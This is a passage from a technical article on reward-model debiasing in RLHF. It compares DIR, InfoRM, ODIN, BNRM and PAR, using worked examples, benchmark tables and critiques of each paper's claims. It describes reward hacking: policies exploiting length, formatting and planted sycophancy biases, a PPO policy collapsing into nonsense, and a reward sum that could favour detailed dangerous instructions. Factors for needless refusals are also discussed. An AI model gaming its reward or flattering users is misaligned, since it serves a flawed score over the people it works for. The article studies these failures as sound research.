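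They then ran PPO on 20,000 prompts, starting from either Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had preference training, or a Llama 3 8B model with only supervised fine-tuning. The comparison included InfoRM, the public Skywork reward model, two reward models designed to reduce length bias, and a simple length penalty.

| Policy and measure | Start | Skywork | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: mean of nine benchmarks | 62.8 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 66.2 |
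| Llama 3.1: mean without TriviaQA | 66.6 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1: MT-Bench win rate against start | – | 51.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3 SFT: mean of nine benchmarks | 55.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 SFT: mean without TriviaQA | 56.6 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3 SFT: MT-Bench win rate against start | – | 49.4 | 46.9 | 56.3 |

DIR beat InfoRM on every row, but most of its benchmark lead on Llama 3.1 comes from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the gain may be due more to how it phrased its answers. Without TriviaQA, DIR's lead over InfoRM shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7. On the other policy, the lead is close to 4 points with or without TriviaQA.

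The win rates also favour DIR. In length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons against a GPT-4 model, the Llama 3.1 policy won 19.7% when trained with DIR and 11.0% when trained with InfoRM. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, DIR's answers averaged 679 tokens, against 754 for the baseline. The way a developer removes length bias matters, because the simple length penalty lowered the Llama 3.1 benchmark average to 61.4, below where it started.

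Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy when style favours the better response. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, style favours the worse response, and in its easy pairs it favours the better one. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but reduced it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. Total accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.

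### Planted flattery and false formatting labels

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of a set of human comparisons. They put it in the preferred response 70% of the time, just like length in the worked example. They repeated this with the phrase in 80% of the data, then measured accuracy on unmodified test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response.

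| Training data with phrase | Test pairs | Standard reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Unmodified | 84.4% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| 40% | Phrase in rejected response | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | Unmodified | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| 80% | Phrase in rejected response | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Without a label for the phrase, InfoRM still achieved at least two-thirds of DIR's improvement on the adversarial pairs. This weakens the objection to general compression, at least for weak signals. When the phrase appears in 40% of the data, it carries only about 0.05 bits of information about the average label, so a bottleneck is likely to drop it. In seven other settings, including some where the phrase was uninformative or marked the worse response, DIR usually beat InfoRM.

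*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a similar test of a different defence, which splits the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts. A planted sycophantic prefix reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data. The model with the split representation lost much less accuracy.

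To test formatting bias, Li and colleagues added false labels to a set of 71,600 comparisons. They marked a bold response as better than the same text without bold in 0.7% of the training pairs, and a list as better than the same content without one in another 1.4%. This was enough to make a standard reward model prefer bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought these rates down to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. It also improved accuracy on three parts of RewardBench by 6.5 to 8.7 points but lowered it on the fourth from 98.3% to 93.0%. This test did not include InfoRM.

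Li and colleagues also trained a reward model with penalties for both length and sycophancy. In the 40% setting, it scored 70.0% on RM-Bench, against 68.4% for a model debiased only for length. But on the adversarial sycophancy pairs it scored 84.4%, against 88.6% for the model debiased only for sycophancy and 82.6% for the standard model. Adding the length penalty therefore removed most of the protection against sycophancy, although the loss was much smaller in the 80% setting. The sycophancy and format experiments measured only reward models, so they don't show how a policy would behave after training on those rewards.

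### ODIN's separate length head

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, uses a reward model with two linear heads on the same features, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of their outputs to the human comparisons. Extra terms increase the length head's correlation with length, push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, and keep the two heads' weights orthogonal. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning.

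ODIN measures dependence with Pearson correlation, which captures only linear relationships. If short, medium and long responses scored 0, 1 and 0, the correlation would be zero even though length determined the score. DIR's classifier can detect such patterns in principle, though Li and colleagues give it only a binary length label.

On a test set where people preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, the correlation between ODIN's quality score and length was −0.03. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the standard reward model. But its accuracy was 82.4% when the preferred response was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter. These figures imply that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard reward model. A likely reason the length bias remained is that ODIN computes the correlation over a batch of different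 prompts, while a preference compares two responses to the same prompt.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found the same discrepancy in another method, which subtracts a fitted length effect from the score. Across five reward models, this subtraction reduced the average size of the overall correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the dependence on length grew on average among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n sampling compares.

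ODIN nevertheless produced better policies in the original tests. Chen and colleagues compared responses of similar length, and both GPT-4 and eight student raters preferred ODIN's to those of a policy trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty. Later re-tests were less favourable. In one cited by Lamparth and colleagues, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. That test compared the policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers were shorter, so it doesn't directly contradict the original result.

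### Detail that goes with length

Removing length can also remove something people value. Suppose people like detail and have no preference for length itself. The more detailed response wins 75% of pairs and is longer in 90% of pairs, regardless of which response wins. Longer responses then win 70% of the time, as in the first example. Knowing whether the winner was more detailed provides 0.19 bits about preferences, but also 0.41 bits about whether the winner was longer. With exact mutual information, optimizing DIR's objective at λ = 1 would discard detail, because the penalty exceeds the benefit whenever λ is above 0.46.

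DIR's length correlation fell only slightly, which suggests that the actual pressure was milder than this. But stronger length corrections have done this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which balancing the training data by length, or using two heads as ODIN does, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length should not affect reward when correctness is held fixed, so that a long wrong answer can't beat a short right one. This is a better target than general neutrality towards length. The paper tests it on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be lengthened or shortened without becoming wrong. Holding quality fixed is much harder for open-ended advice, where extra detail may be what makes an answer good.

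### Who names the bias

Length can be measured automatically, and Li and colleagues knew where the flattering phrase was because they had inserted it. Real flattery takes many forms, so a developer would need people or another model to label it, and their errors would become part of the training signal.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses software to search preference data for surface features that predict the label, without starting from a list of suspected biases. On RewardBench2, it found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals did so. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. That subset may contain no shortcut, or it may contain one that the search could not express.

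A developer can also restrict what the reward model can use. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from scores on a written rubric, which leaves less room to learn biases that the rubric doesn't represent. Biases that it does represent can still enter through the labels. The fitted reward had a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the constitution used for labelling discouraged it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could turn it into a penalty, and ratings then depended much less on whether users said they liked a text. A rubric has the opposite weakness to DIR, since any good quality missing from the rubric is also hard to learn.

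### Biases that nobody named

Suppressing one bias can make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and ran each penalty strength with four random seeds. At the highest strength, average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable at predicting which answers were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

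The explanation may be that careful answers often need extra words for qualifications, which are lost when answers are shortened, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This result may not carry over to DIR, which changes the reward model rather than adding a penalty during reinforcement learning, and which raised TriviaQA accuracy in its tests. But DIR doesn't discourage the reward model from using features that b doesn't describe, whereas a general bottleneck at least penalizes the use of all of them.

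Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish removing a bias from replacing it or overcorrecting, even if the score uses the true reward. The same reward model can produce any of these outcomes, depending on the starting policy. They reviewed 30 published defences and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend optimizing at least two starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses.

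## The Bayesian non-negative reward model: how it works

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) is meant to weaken spurious features that nobody has named, whereas DIR protects only against biases that a developer has named in advance. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward as a sum of many non-negative contributions and use a training objective that is supposed to keep most of them close to zero. They released the paper in February 2026, and it appeared at ICML that year.

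### Factors that can only add

BNRM's structure comes from non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a matrix of non-negative numbers, V, as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices, W and H. Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999) made the idea well known.

Suppose V counts four words in three documents:

| | goal | match | price | bank |
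|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Document 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two factors, sport (2, 1, 0, 0) and finance (0, 0, 1, 2), reproduce the table exactly. Document 1 is twice the sport factor, document 2 is three times the finance factor, and document 3 is the sum of the two factors.

If negative numbers are allowed, another pair of factors fits equally well: an average document, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), and a contrast, (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). Document 1 is twice the average plus twice the contrast, which cancels the finance words. Neither factor is a recognizable topic, and every document uses the average one. Non-negativity rules this solution out. A factor that contains finance words can't be used for document 1, because no other factor can subtract them. Factors therefore tend to be small and separate, and each document tends to use only a few.

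This works because each document supplies many measurements, one for every word in the vocabulary. BNRM has only one reward per response, which matters for Duan and colleagues' claim that their factors are unique.

### The model of how preferences arise

BNRM describes each response by K activations, θ₁ to θ_K, which measure how strongly each factor is present. A single list of weights, Φ₁ to Φ_K, applies to all responses. The model assumes that preferences arise in four steps:

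1. Each weight Φₖ comes from a Gamma distribution.
2. For each response, each activation θₖ comes from another Gamma distribution.
3. The reward is r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.
4. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

A Gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a mean of a/b, where a is its shape and b is its rate. When the shape is below 1, most draws are tiny and a few are large. With a shape of 0.1 and a rate of 1, the mean is 0.1, about 66% of draws are below 0.01 and about 2% are above 1. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 10, the mean is the same, but only 10% of draws are below 0.01 and almost none exceed 1. The assumption of sparsity therefore depends on the shape, which Duan and colleagues do not list in their table of training settings.

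The random activations represent ambiguity in a particular response, which people might reasonably judge in different ways, while the random weights represent uncertainty about how much each factor matters in general, since the evidence for this is limited.

### Training

Given these assumptions, Bayesian inference would in principle find the activations and weights that best explain the annotators' choices. The exact calculation is intractable, so Duan and colleagues train a network to approximate it, much as InfoRM does.

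The language model reads a prompt and response and produces a vector. Two small networks turn that vector into a shape k and a scale λ for every factor. These define a Weibull distribution, another distribution over non-negative numbers, from which training draws the activation:

θ = λ · (−log(1 − u))^(1/k), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1

As with InfoRM's Gaussian codes, this lets gradients pass through k and λ. With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, the draws at u = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.76. Raising k to 20 gives 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52, so a large k makes the activation almost deterministic. The weights also have Weibull distributions, but these don't depend on the response.

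The network's output for each factor passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to give the scale λ. When the output is negative, λ and every draw are zero, which switches the factor off for that response.

For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + η[KL(q(θ_w) ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q(θ_l) ‖ p(θ))] + η · KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ))

Here q stands for the learned Weibull distributions and p for the Gamma priors, and η plays the same role as InfoRM's β.

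Duan and colleagues credit these terms with enforcing sparsity, but the formula gives a more complicated picture. For an activation with mean m, the KL is

b·m − a·log m + terms that depend only on k and the prior

With a shape a of 0.1 and a rate b of 1, the first two terms add up to 1.00 at m = 1, 0.33 at m = 0.1 and 1.38 at m = 0.000001. The sum is lowest at the prior's mean, 0.1. Switching a factor off almost completely is therefore penalised more than raising its mean activation to 1. At exactly zero the KL is infinite, so working code has to keep λ slightly above zero in this term. The prior favours sparsity in the sense that most draws of a factor are near zero and a few are large, but this randomness is unrelated to the response's content. The zeros that depend on content come from the ReLU, and the latent KL term penalises them.

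The KL penalty is weak because Duan and colleagues set its weight, η, to 0.00001. The calculation that gave a limit of 6.9 nats per pair for InfoRM's latent KL at β = 0.1 gives a limit of roughly 69,000 nats here.

Standard Bayesian inference would give the activation terms a coefficient of 1. All pairs share the same weights, so the weight term would count only once across the dataset. With 40,000 comparisons, that is 1/40,000 = 0.000025 per pair. If the training code averages the loss over pairs, as is usual, η = 0.00001 is about right for the weights but 100,000 times too small for the activations. BNRM is therefore much closer to an ordinary reward model with an unusual output layer than you would expect from its derivation.

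### Silencing a length factor

Duan and colleagues expect sparse weights to remove biases found throughout the dataset. A small example with three factors shows how this could happen. Response A is short and correct, while response B is longer and partly wrong.

| Factor | Activation in A | Activation in B | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
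| Length | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.02 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.6 and B scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.0, so the model gives A a 40% chance of being preferred. When the weight on length falls to 0.02, A scores 2.40 and B scores 1.53, and A's chance rises to 71%. The length factor is still active in B but hardly affects the result. A policy that padded B without improving it would need a length activation of about 45, thirty times the original, to match A's score.

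Getting the weight down to 0.02 is difficult. In the earlier example of a bottleneck that keeps length, the best-fitting reward gave the longer response an extra 0.85. In BNRM, a weight of 0.85 on a length factor reduces the preference loss by the 0.08 bits that length added in that example, or 0.055 nats per pair. With a prior rate of 1, the latent KL term adds less than 0.00001 to the loss for this factor. The sparsity penalty would have to be several thousand times stronger to remove it.

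Length would lose its weight if other factors already explained the preferences it predicts, or if it led to enough wrong predictions in training. But in either case the preference loss would be mainly responsible, as it is in any reward model. Like InfoRM, BNRM can't distinguish a spurious feature that predicts the label from a real one.

The encoder also might not give length its own factor. If it spreads length across the factors for detail, step-by-step structure and formatting, the model cannot remove its effect through any single weight without also removing something useful.

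Even a factor with a weight near zero can affect the reward, because the reward depends on the product of weight and activation. Dividing a weight by 50 and multiplying that factor's activations by 50 leaves every reward unchanged. At this η, the priors only weakly discourage extreme scales. Determining whether a factor matters therefore requires measuring how much the product of its weight and activation varies between responses.

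### Which ingredient does the work?

Non-negativity, sparsity and randomness are all supposed to help, and Duan and colleagues present them as a package. They could have quite different effects.

Non-negativity stops factors from cancelling each other, which may make them easier to interpret, but it hardly restricts which preferences the model can represent. Suppose an ordinary reward model subtracts 0.01 for every token in a response of up to 1,024 tokens. A non-negative model can have a factor for unused tokens (1,024 minus the length) with a weight of +0.01. This raises every reward by 10.24, so every comparison stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a floor at zero doesn't by itself protect against over-optimization.

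Duan and colleagues argue that BNRM's final sum is no less expressive than an ordinary linear output layer, because the language model that produces the activations can capture complicated interactions. This is a fair reply to the worry that BNRM is too simple to learn real preferences, but the same language model can also represent complicated shortcuts.

Sparsity could give more protection. If only a few factors are active in each response, an odd detail has fewer ways to affect the score. Features that the encoder detects but that don't help with prediction also have little influence if most weights are close to zero. Sparsity is the part of the design most likely to help with noisy labels, since it leaves the model less capacity to memorize individual pairs.

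Randomness blurs small differences between responses, as it does in InfoRM, but the preference loss strongly pushes the encoder to remove it. A reward gap of exactly 2 has a loss of 0.13. If noise makes the gap 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the average loss is 0.36. Raising k reduces the noise, and each extra nat of latent KL adds only 0.00001 to the loss. Alemi and colleagues found that networks learned to reduce their noise when the bottleneck penalty was very small, and BNRM's loss favours the same behaviour. The values of k after training would show how much noise remains.

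Random activations also don't ensure that BNRM is more uncertain about unfamiliar responses or gives them lower rewards. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) proposes a reward model that becomes more uncertain further from its training data. BNRM's encoder can output any level of uncertainty for an unfamiliar response, because the training loss covers only the responses in the dataset. The reward formula also doesn't penalize a policy for writing responses whose scores are uncertain.

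Duan and colleagues do not report removing one ingredient at a time, which would be the natural way to separate these effects. A version with signed weights would test the effect of non-negativity, one with a strictly positive function in place of the ReLU would test that of exact zeros, and one that used the mean activation instead of a random draw would test that of randomness.

The researchers' closest test of what the latent KL terms contribute was to vary η, the weight on those terms, in a model built on Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, and trained on 40,000 comparisons. Settings at either extreme reduced accuracy. Even at the worst setting, 0.000001, which is a tenth of the usual value, BNRM scored 72.7% on RewardBench, against 64.5% for the standard reward model. In the paper's main results, the same base model with the same number of comparisons scored 72.5% at the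 usual η. Weakening the latent KL terms tenfold therefore made little difference on this benchmark, and most of the gain over the standard model probably comes from something else.

That could be due to the non-negative output layer or the ReLU, but BNRM also has extra network layers between the language model and the score, and Duan and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times the baseline's. A control with the same layers and learning rate but an ordinary signed output would show how much the non-negative design could explain.

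### Merits without a ceiling, faults with a floor

No factor in BNRM can subtract from the reward. A fault can lower the reward only by reducing the activation of some merit, such as harmlessness. Once that activation reaches zero, the response can get worse in that respect without lowering the reward further.

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. The non-negative reward model scores responses on detail and structure, each with a weight of 1, and on harmlessness, with a weight of 3. A signed model scores detail and structure the same way but subtracts 3 for every dangerous instruction.

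| Response | Detail | Structure | Harmlessness | BNRM reward | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| One dangerous instruction | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Five dangerous instructions | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.8 | −9.2 |

Both models score the refusal higher than a response with one dangerous instruction. With five instructions, the non-negative model scores the dangerous response higher, because its harmlessness score cannot fall any further while the added detail keeps raising the total. In the signed model, the deduction grows with the number of faults.

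BNRM could avoid this if the encoder switched off the detail factor whenever it detected dangerous content. The encoder's input is the whole response, so it has the information to do this, but it will learn to do so only if the training comparisons include enough detailed but dangerous answers that were rejected. The non-negative design gives no reason to expect the encoder to learn this.

The total reward also has no upper limit. The ReLU prevents λ from falling below zero but lets it grow without bound, and the weights have no maximum. The latent KL term penalises large activations only while the reward model is being trained. Once the reward model is fixed, a policy can raise its reward by strengthening an active factor or by adding content that activates more factors. How much it can raise the reward depends on how the encoder behaves on responses unlike those in the dataset.

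### What the factors respond to

One attraction of BNRM is that developers can look at its factors separately. To interpret one, Duan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the factor's weight and the responses that activated it most strongly, then asked for a name, a description and a judgement of whether the factor marked good or bad behaviour. They publish three of these case studies, chosen from the 20 factors with the largest weights:

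| Factor | Weight | GPT-5's interpretation | Example response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 343 | 0.0302 | Safety mistakes and low-quality replies | Refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon |
| 238 | 0.0293 | Very short answers and refusals | Rewrites one sentence in alternating capitals |
| 491 | 0.0289 | Step-by-step instructional writing | Explains the rules of ice hockey |

Factor 343, a factor for bad answers, has the largest of the three weights. GPT-5 describes it as responding to needless refusals and to explicit guidance on violence or crime. Its activation for the refusal to explain balloons is 0.97, so it adds 0.97 × 0.0302 = 0.029 to that response's reward, even though the annotated data mark the response as the worse of its pair.

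GPT-5 could label a factor's role "Reward", "Penalty" or "Mixed". "Penalty" can describe the responses that activate a factor but not the factor's effect on the score, because each factor contributes the product of two non-negative numbers, which can't lower the reward. If BNRM ranks the balloon refusal correctly, other factors must add enough to the better response's score to outweigh the 0.029.

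Duan and colleagues also identify factors for unsafe compliance and meaningless output (numbers 691 and 2), but they don't publish the factors' weights. If the weights are practically zero, the factors are harmless and would be a good example of the debiasing they describe. If the weights are positive, a policy gains reward by writing dangerous or meaningless text, unless doing so lowers other activations by more. Publishing the two weights, together with typical activations, would show which is the case.

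The other two case studies also complicate the claim that sparse weights suppress superficial features. Factor 491 responds to numbered steps, bullet lists and subheadings, and GPT-5 describes it as capturing style more than correctness. Such formatting is a standard example of a spurious feature, yet the factor has one of the 20 largest weights. Factor 238 rewards brevity, which may offset part of the reward for length. That would reduce length bias on average but would not make the reward independent of length.

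These case studies explain only a small part of the score. Moving factor 343 from its highest activation to zero changes the reward by 0.029, which would shift a prediction from 50% to 50.7%. An 80% prediction requires a reward gap of 1.39, or the combined effect of about 47 factors of that size. The factor numbers run past 900, so many factors could contribute, and a developer who understands three of them, or even 20, may still not know why one response scored higher than another.

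Duan and colleagues also describe two ways in which the weights help on RewardBench. They count 1,936 pairs (64.9% of the test set) in which the activations already favour the better response and the weights widen the gap. In another 761 pairs (25.5%), the activations alone would favour the worse response, but weights near zero remove the misleading factors.

Together these make up 90.4% of all pairs. If BNRM ranked them all correctly, its accuracy would be at least 90.4%, but the Gemma-2B model that Duan and colleagues say they use for this analysis averages 72.5% on RewardBench. Either the counts include pairs that the model still gets wrong, or they come from a different model. So we shouldn't read the 25.5% as the share of pairs in which the weights corrected an error.

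### Are the factors unique?

Interpreting a factor is more useful if another training run would find the same one. Duan and colleagues claim that BNRM's decomposition is guaranteed to be unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors. They rely on a 2023 result by Gillis and Rajkó on when non-negative matrix factorization has a unique solution.

One of the two conditions they take from it is a "selective window", a measurement that depends on only one factor. The word counts at the start of this section satisfy this condition, because "goal" appears only in the sport factor and "price" only in the finance factor. In BNRM the only measurement of a response is its reward, which depends on every factor with a positive weight, so the condition could hold only if all the weights except one were zero.

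An example with two responses and two factors shows the problem. Both weights are 1, and the rewards are 2 for response A and 1 for response B.

| Decomposition | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate factors | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| One shared factor | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Both factors in both responses | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

All three give the same rewards, so no set of human comparisons could distinguish them. The other condition, sparsity, rules out the third. The first two are equally sparse, with one active factor per response, but they differ on whether A and B have anything in common. Reordering or rescaling the factors doesn't turn one into the other.

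Real training is even less certain, because people only choose between two responses and don't provide the rewards themselves. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to BNRM.

Duan and colleagues' bound on generalization error has a similar problem. The bound comes from sparse coding, which describes an input as a combination of a few vectors from a dictionary, and it loosens as those vectors become harder to tell apart. In BNRM each dictionary entry is a single number, and any two positive numbers point in the same direction. The bound's measure of distinctness is therefore zero whenever two or more factors are active, which makes the bound infinite.

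BNRM's factors may still be similar from run to run, because the runs start from pretrained language models that already represent concepts such as refusal. Duan and colleagues compared factors across random seeds, model sizes and datasets, and report that BNRM recovered seven families of factors in every setting. For example, safety refusal is factor 343 in the main run and corresponds to factors 205, 823 and 917 in others.

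The detailed results are less consistent than that summary. Some families have no matching factor in some runs. Factors 823 and 662 each appear under both safety refusal and unsafe compliance, which are opposite responses to a dangerous request. A factor that is active in both can't reward refusing without also rewarding compliance. Factor 343 has the same ambiguity, since it is listed as safety refusal in the stability test but also responds to explicit harmful guidance in the case study.

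These matches suggest that BNRM regularly develops factors related to safety. They are weaker evidence that it separates good safety behaviour from bad, which the reward must do. A stricter test would run two independently trained models on the same responses and measure how closely the activations of supposedly matching factors agree. Setting one factor's weight to zero and recording which rankings change would then show whether the factor's name describes its effect on the reward.

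## Bounded non-negative rewards: passing the score through a sigmoid

BNRM's reward cannot fall below zero, but its sum of factors can grow without limit. A simpler defence leaves the reward model unchanged and passes its score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a fixed range, before reinforcement learning. Raising an already high score then adds very little to the policy's reward.

### Preference As Reward

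Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the SFT model writes M reference responses, and the reward model scores them as well as the policy's response. The policy's reward is

r_PAR = (1/M) · [σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)]

where r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref,m is the score of the m-th reference. Each term is the Bradley-Terry formula from reward-model training. PAR's reward is therefore the reward model's own estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's response to one from the SFT model, a number between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues use 10 references by default, but a single one gave similar training curves.

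Subtracting the reference's score removes each prompt's arbitrary constant, so zero means that the response scored the same as the reference. Without a reference, the policy would earn a reward of nearly 1 for any response to a prompt on which every response scored around 8. A sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR with one reference.

The table shows how the incentive fades as the margin over a single reference grows.

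| Margin over the reference | PAR reward | Gain from one more point | Equivalent KL weight on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0016 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 110 |

The last column shows 0.005, the weight of the policy KL penalty in Fu and colleagues' experiments, divided by the slope of the sigmoid. This is the weight at which raw scores would give the same balance between reward and penalty as PAR. It rises from 0.02 at a margin of 0 to 2 at a margin of 6, so PAR acts like a KL penalty that gets stricter as the score rises.

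Fu and colleagues derive the method from two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so its margin starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

### What the floor and the ceiling each do

Suppose three responses to a prompt have margins of −10, 2 and 10. The first is terrible, the second is good, and the third is a bad response that the reward model overrates.

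| Reward | Terrible (−10) | Good (2) | Overrated (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margin | −10 | 2 | 10 |
| Floor at 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Ceiling at 2 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| PAR | 0.00005 | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| PAR minus 1 | −0.99995 | −0.119 | −0.00005 |
| Log-sigmoid | −10.00005 | −0.127 | −0.00005 |

With only a floor, the overrated response keeps its 8-point lead over the good one. A ceiling at 2 removes the lead, and PAR cuts it to 0.119. Subtracting 1 from PAR makes every reward negative but, like any constant shift, doesn't change which policy is best.

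The floor limits the penalty for a terrible response, which makes training less noisy. It also weakens the incentive to improve such responses, because raising the margin from −10 to −6 increases the PAR reward by only 0.0024.

An abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* on the ICML site states the first principle more precisely, saying that the reward should be "upper bounded". In an experiment that supports this wording, Fu and colleagues capped the raw score at 5 without adding a floor, and found that lower caps reduced over-optimization.

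*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found the same with a method that uses a reward model to steer an 8-billion-parameter model's choice of each token. Without a cap, stronger steering raised the average reward, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline.

### A saturating reward that is never positive

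The last row of the table comes from an earlier method. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the sigmoid:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a response is good with probability σ(r − r_ref). Their ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the SFT model by its probability of being good, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Sampling from the SFT model and keeping only good responses would give the same distribution. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the SFT probabilities by exp(u/λ). At λ = 1, it matches the ideal policy if u is the log of the probability of being good, which gives the formula above. Other values of λ raise that probability to the power 1/λ.

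Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. The best policy trained on raw scores at λ = 1 favours the second response over the first by a factor of about 10, relative to the SFT model. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

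The log-sigmoid is always negative and has no floor, yet above the reference it levels off in almost the same way as PAR, so saturation doesn't require a non-negative reward. Below the reference, the log-sigmoid is close to a straight line. Raising the score from −10 to −6 adds almost 4 points to the reward, so there is still a strong incentive to improve the worst responses.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons and used them to train a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw one at every KL distance, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM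 2. They also wrote fewer lists and told users to see a professional less often. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

### PPO with PAR and its rivals

Fu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Google's Gemma2-2B. They used about 33,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and repeated the tests with 43,000 from Anthropic's helpful set. The reward model ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. PPO made one pass through the prompts, and every method used the KL penalty and the same small length penalty.

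The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The symbols μ, s, min and max are the running mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores during training.

| Method | Reward used in PPO | Win rate after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Mean-std | (r − μ)/s | 0.0% | 69.9% |
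| Clip | r, kept within μ ± s | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Minmax | (r − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile) | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Weight averaging | score from five averaged models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | quality score | 0.0% | 69.0% |

The raw-score policy had collapsed by the end of the epoch. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace and defence, it wrote ornate nonsense about "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks". PAR did best, but it led Minmax by 3.8 points in this table and by 4.4 without the length adjustment, less than the "at least 5 percentage points" stated in the abstract.

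Fu and colleagues also tested the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their own test prompts (last column), and by that measure every method did about equally well. PAR's chosen checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower than its final one, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. PAR made it much easier to stop training at a good point, but it didn't produce a better policy than raw PPO stopped at the right time.

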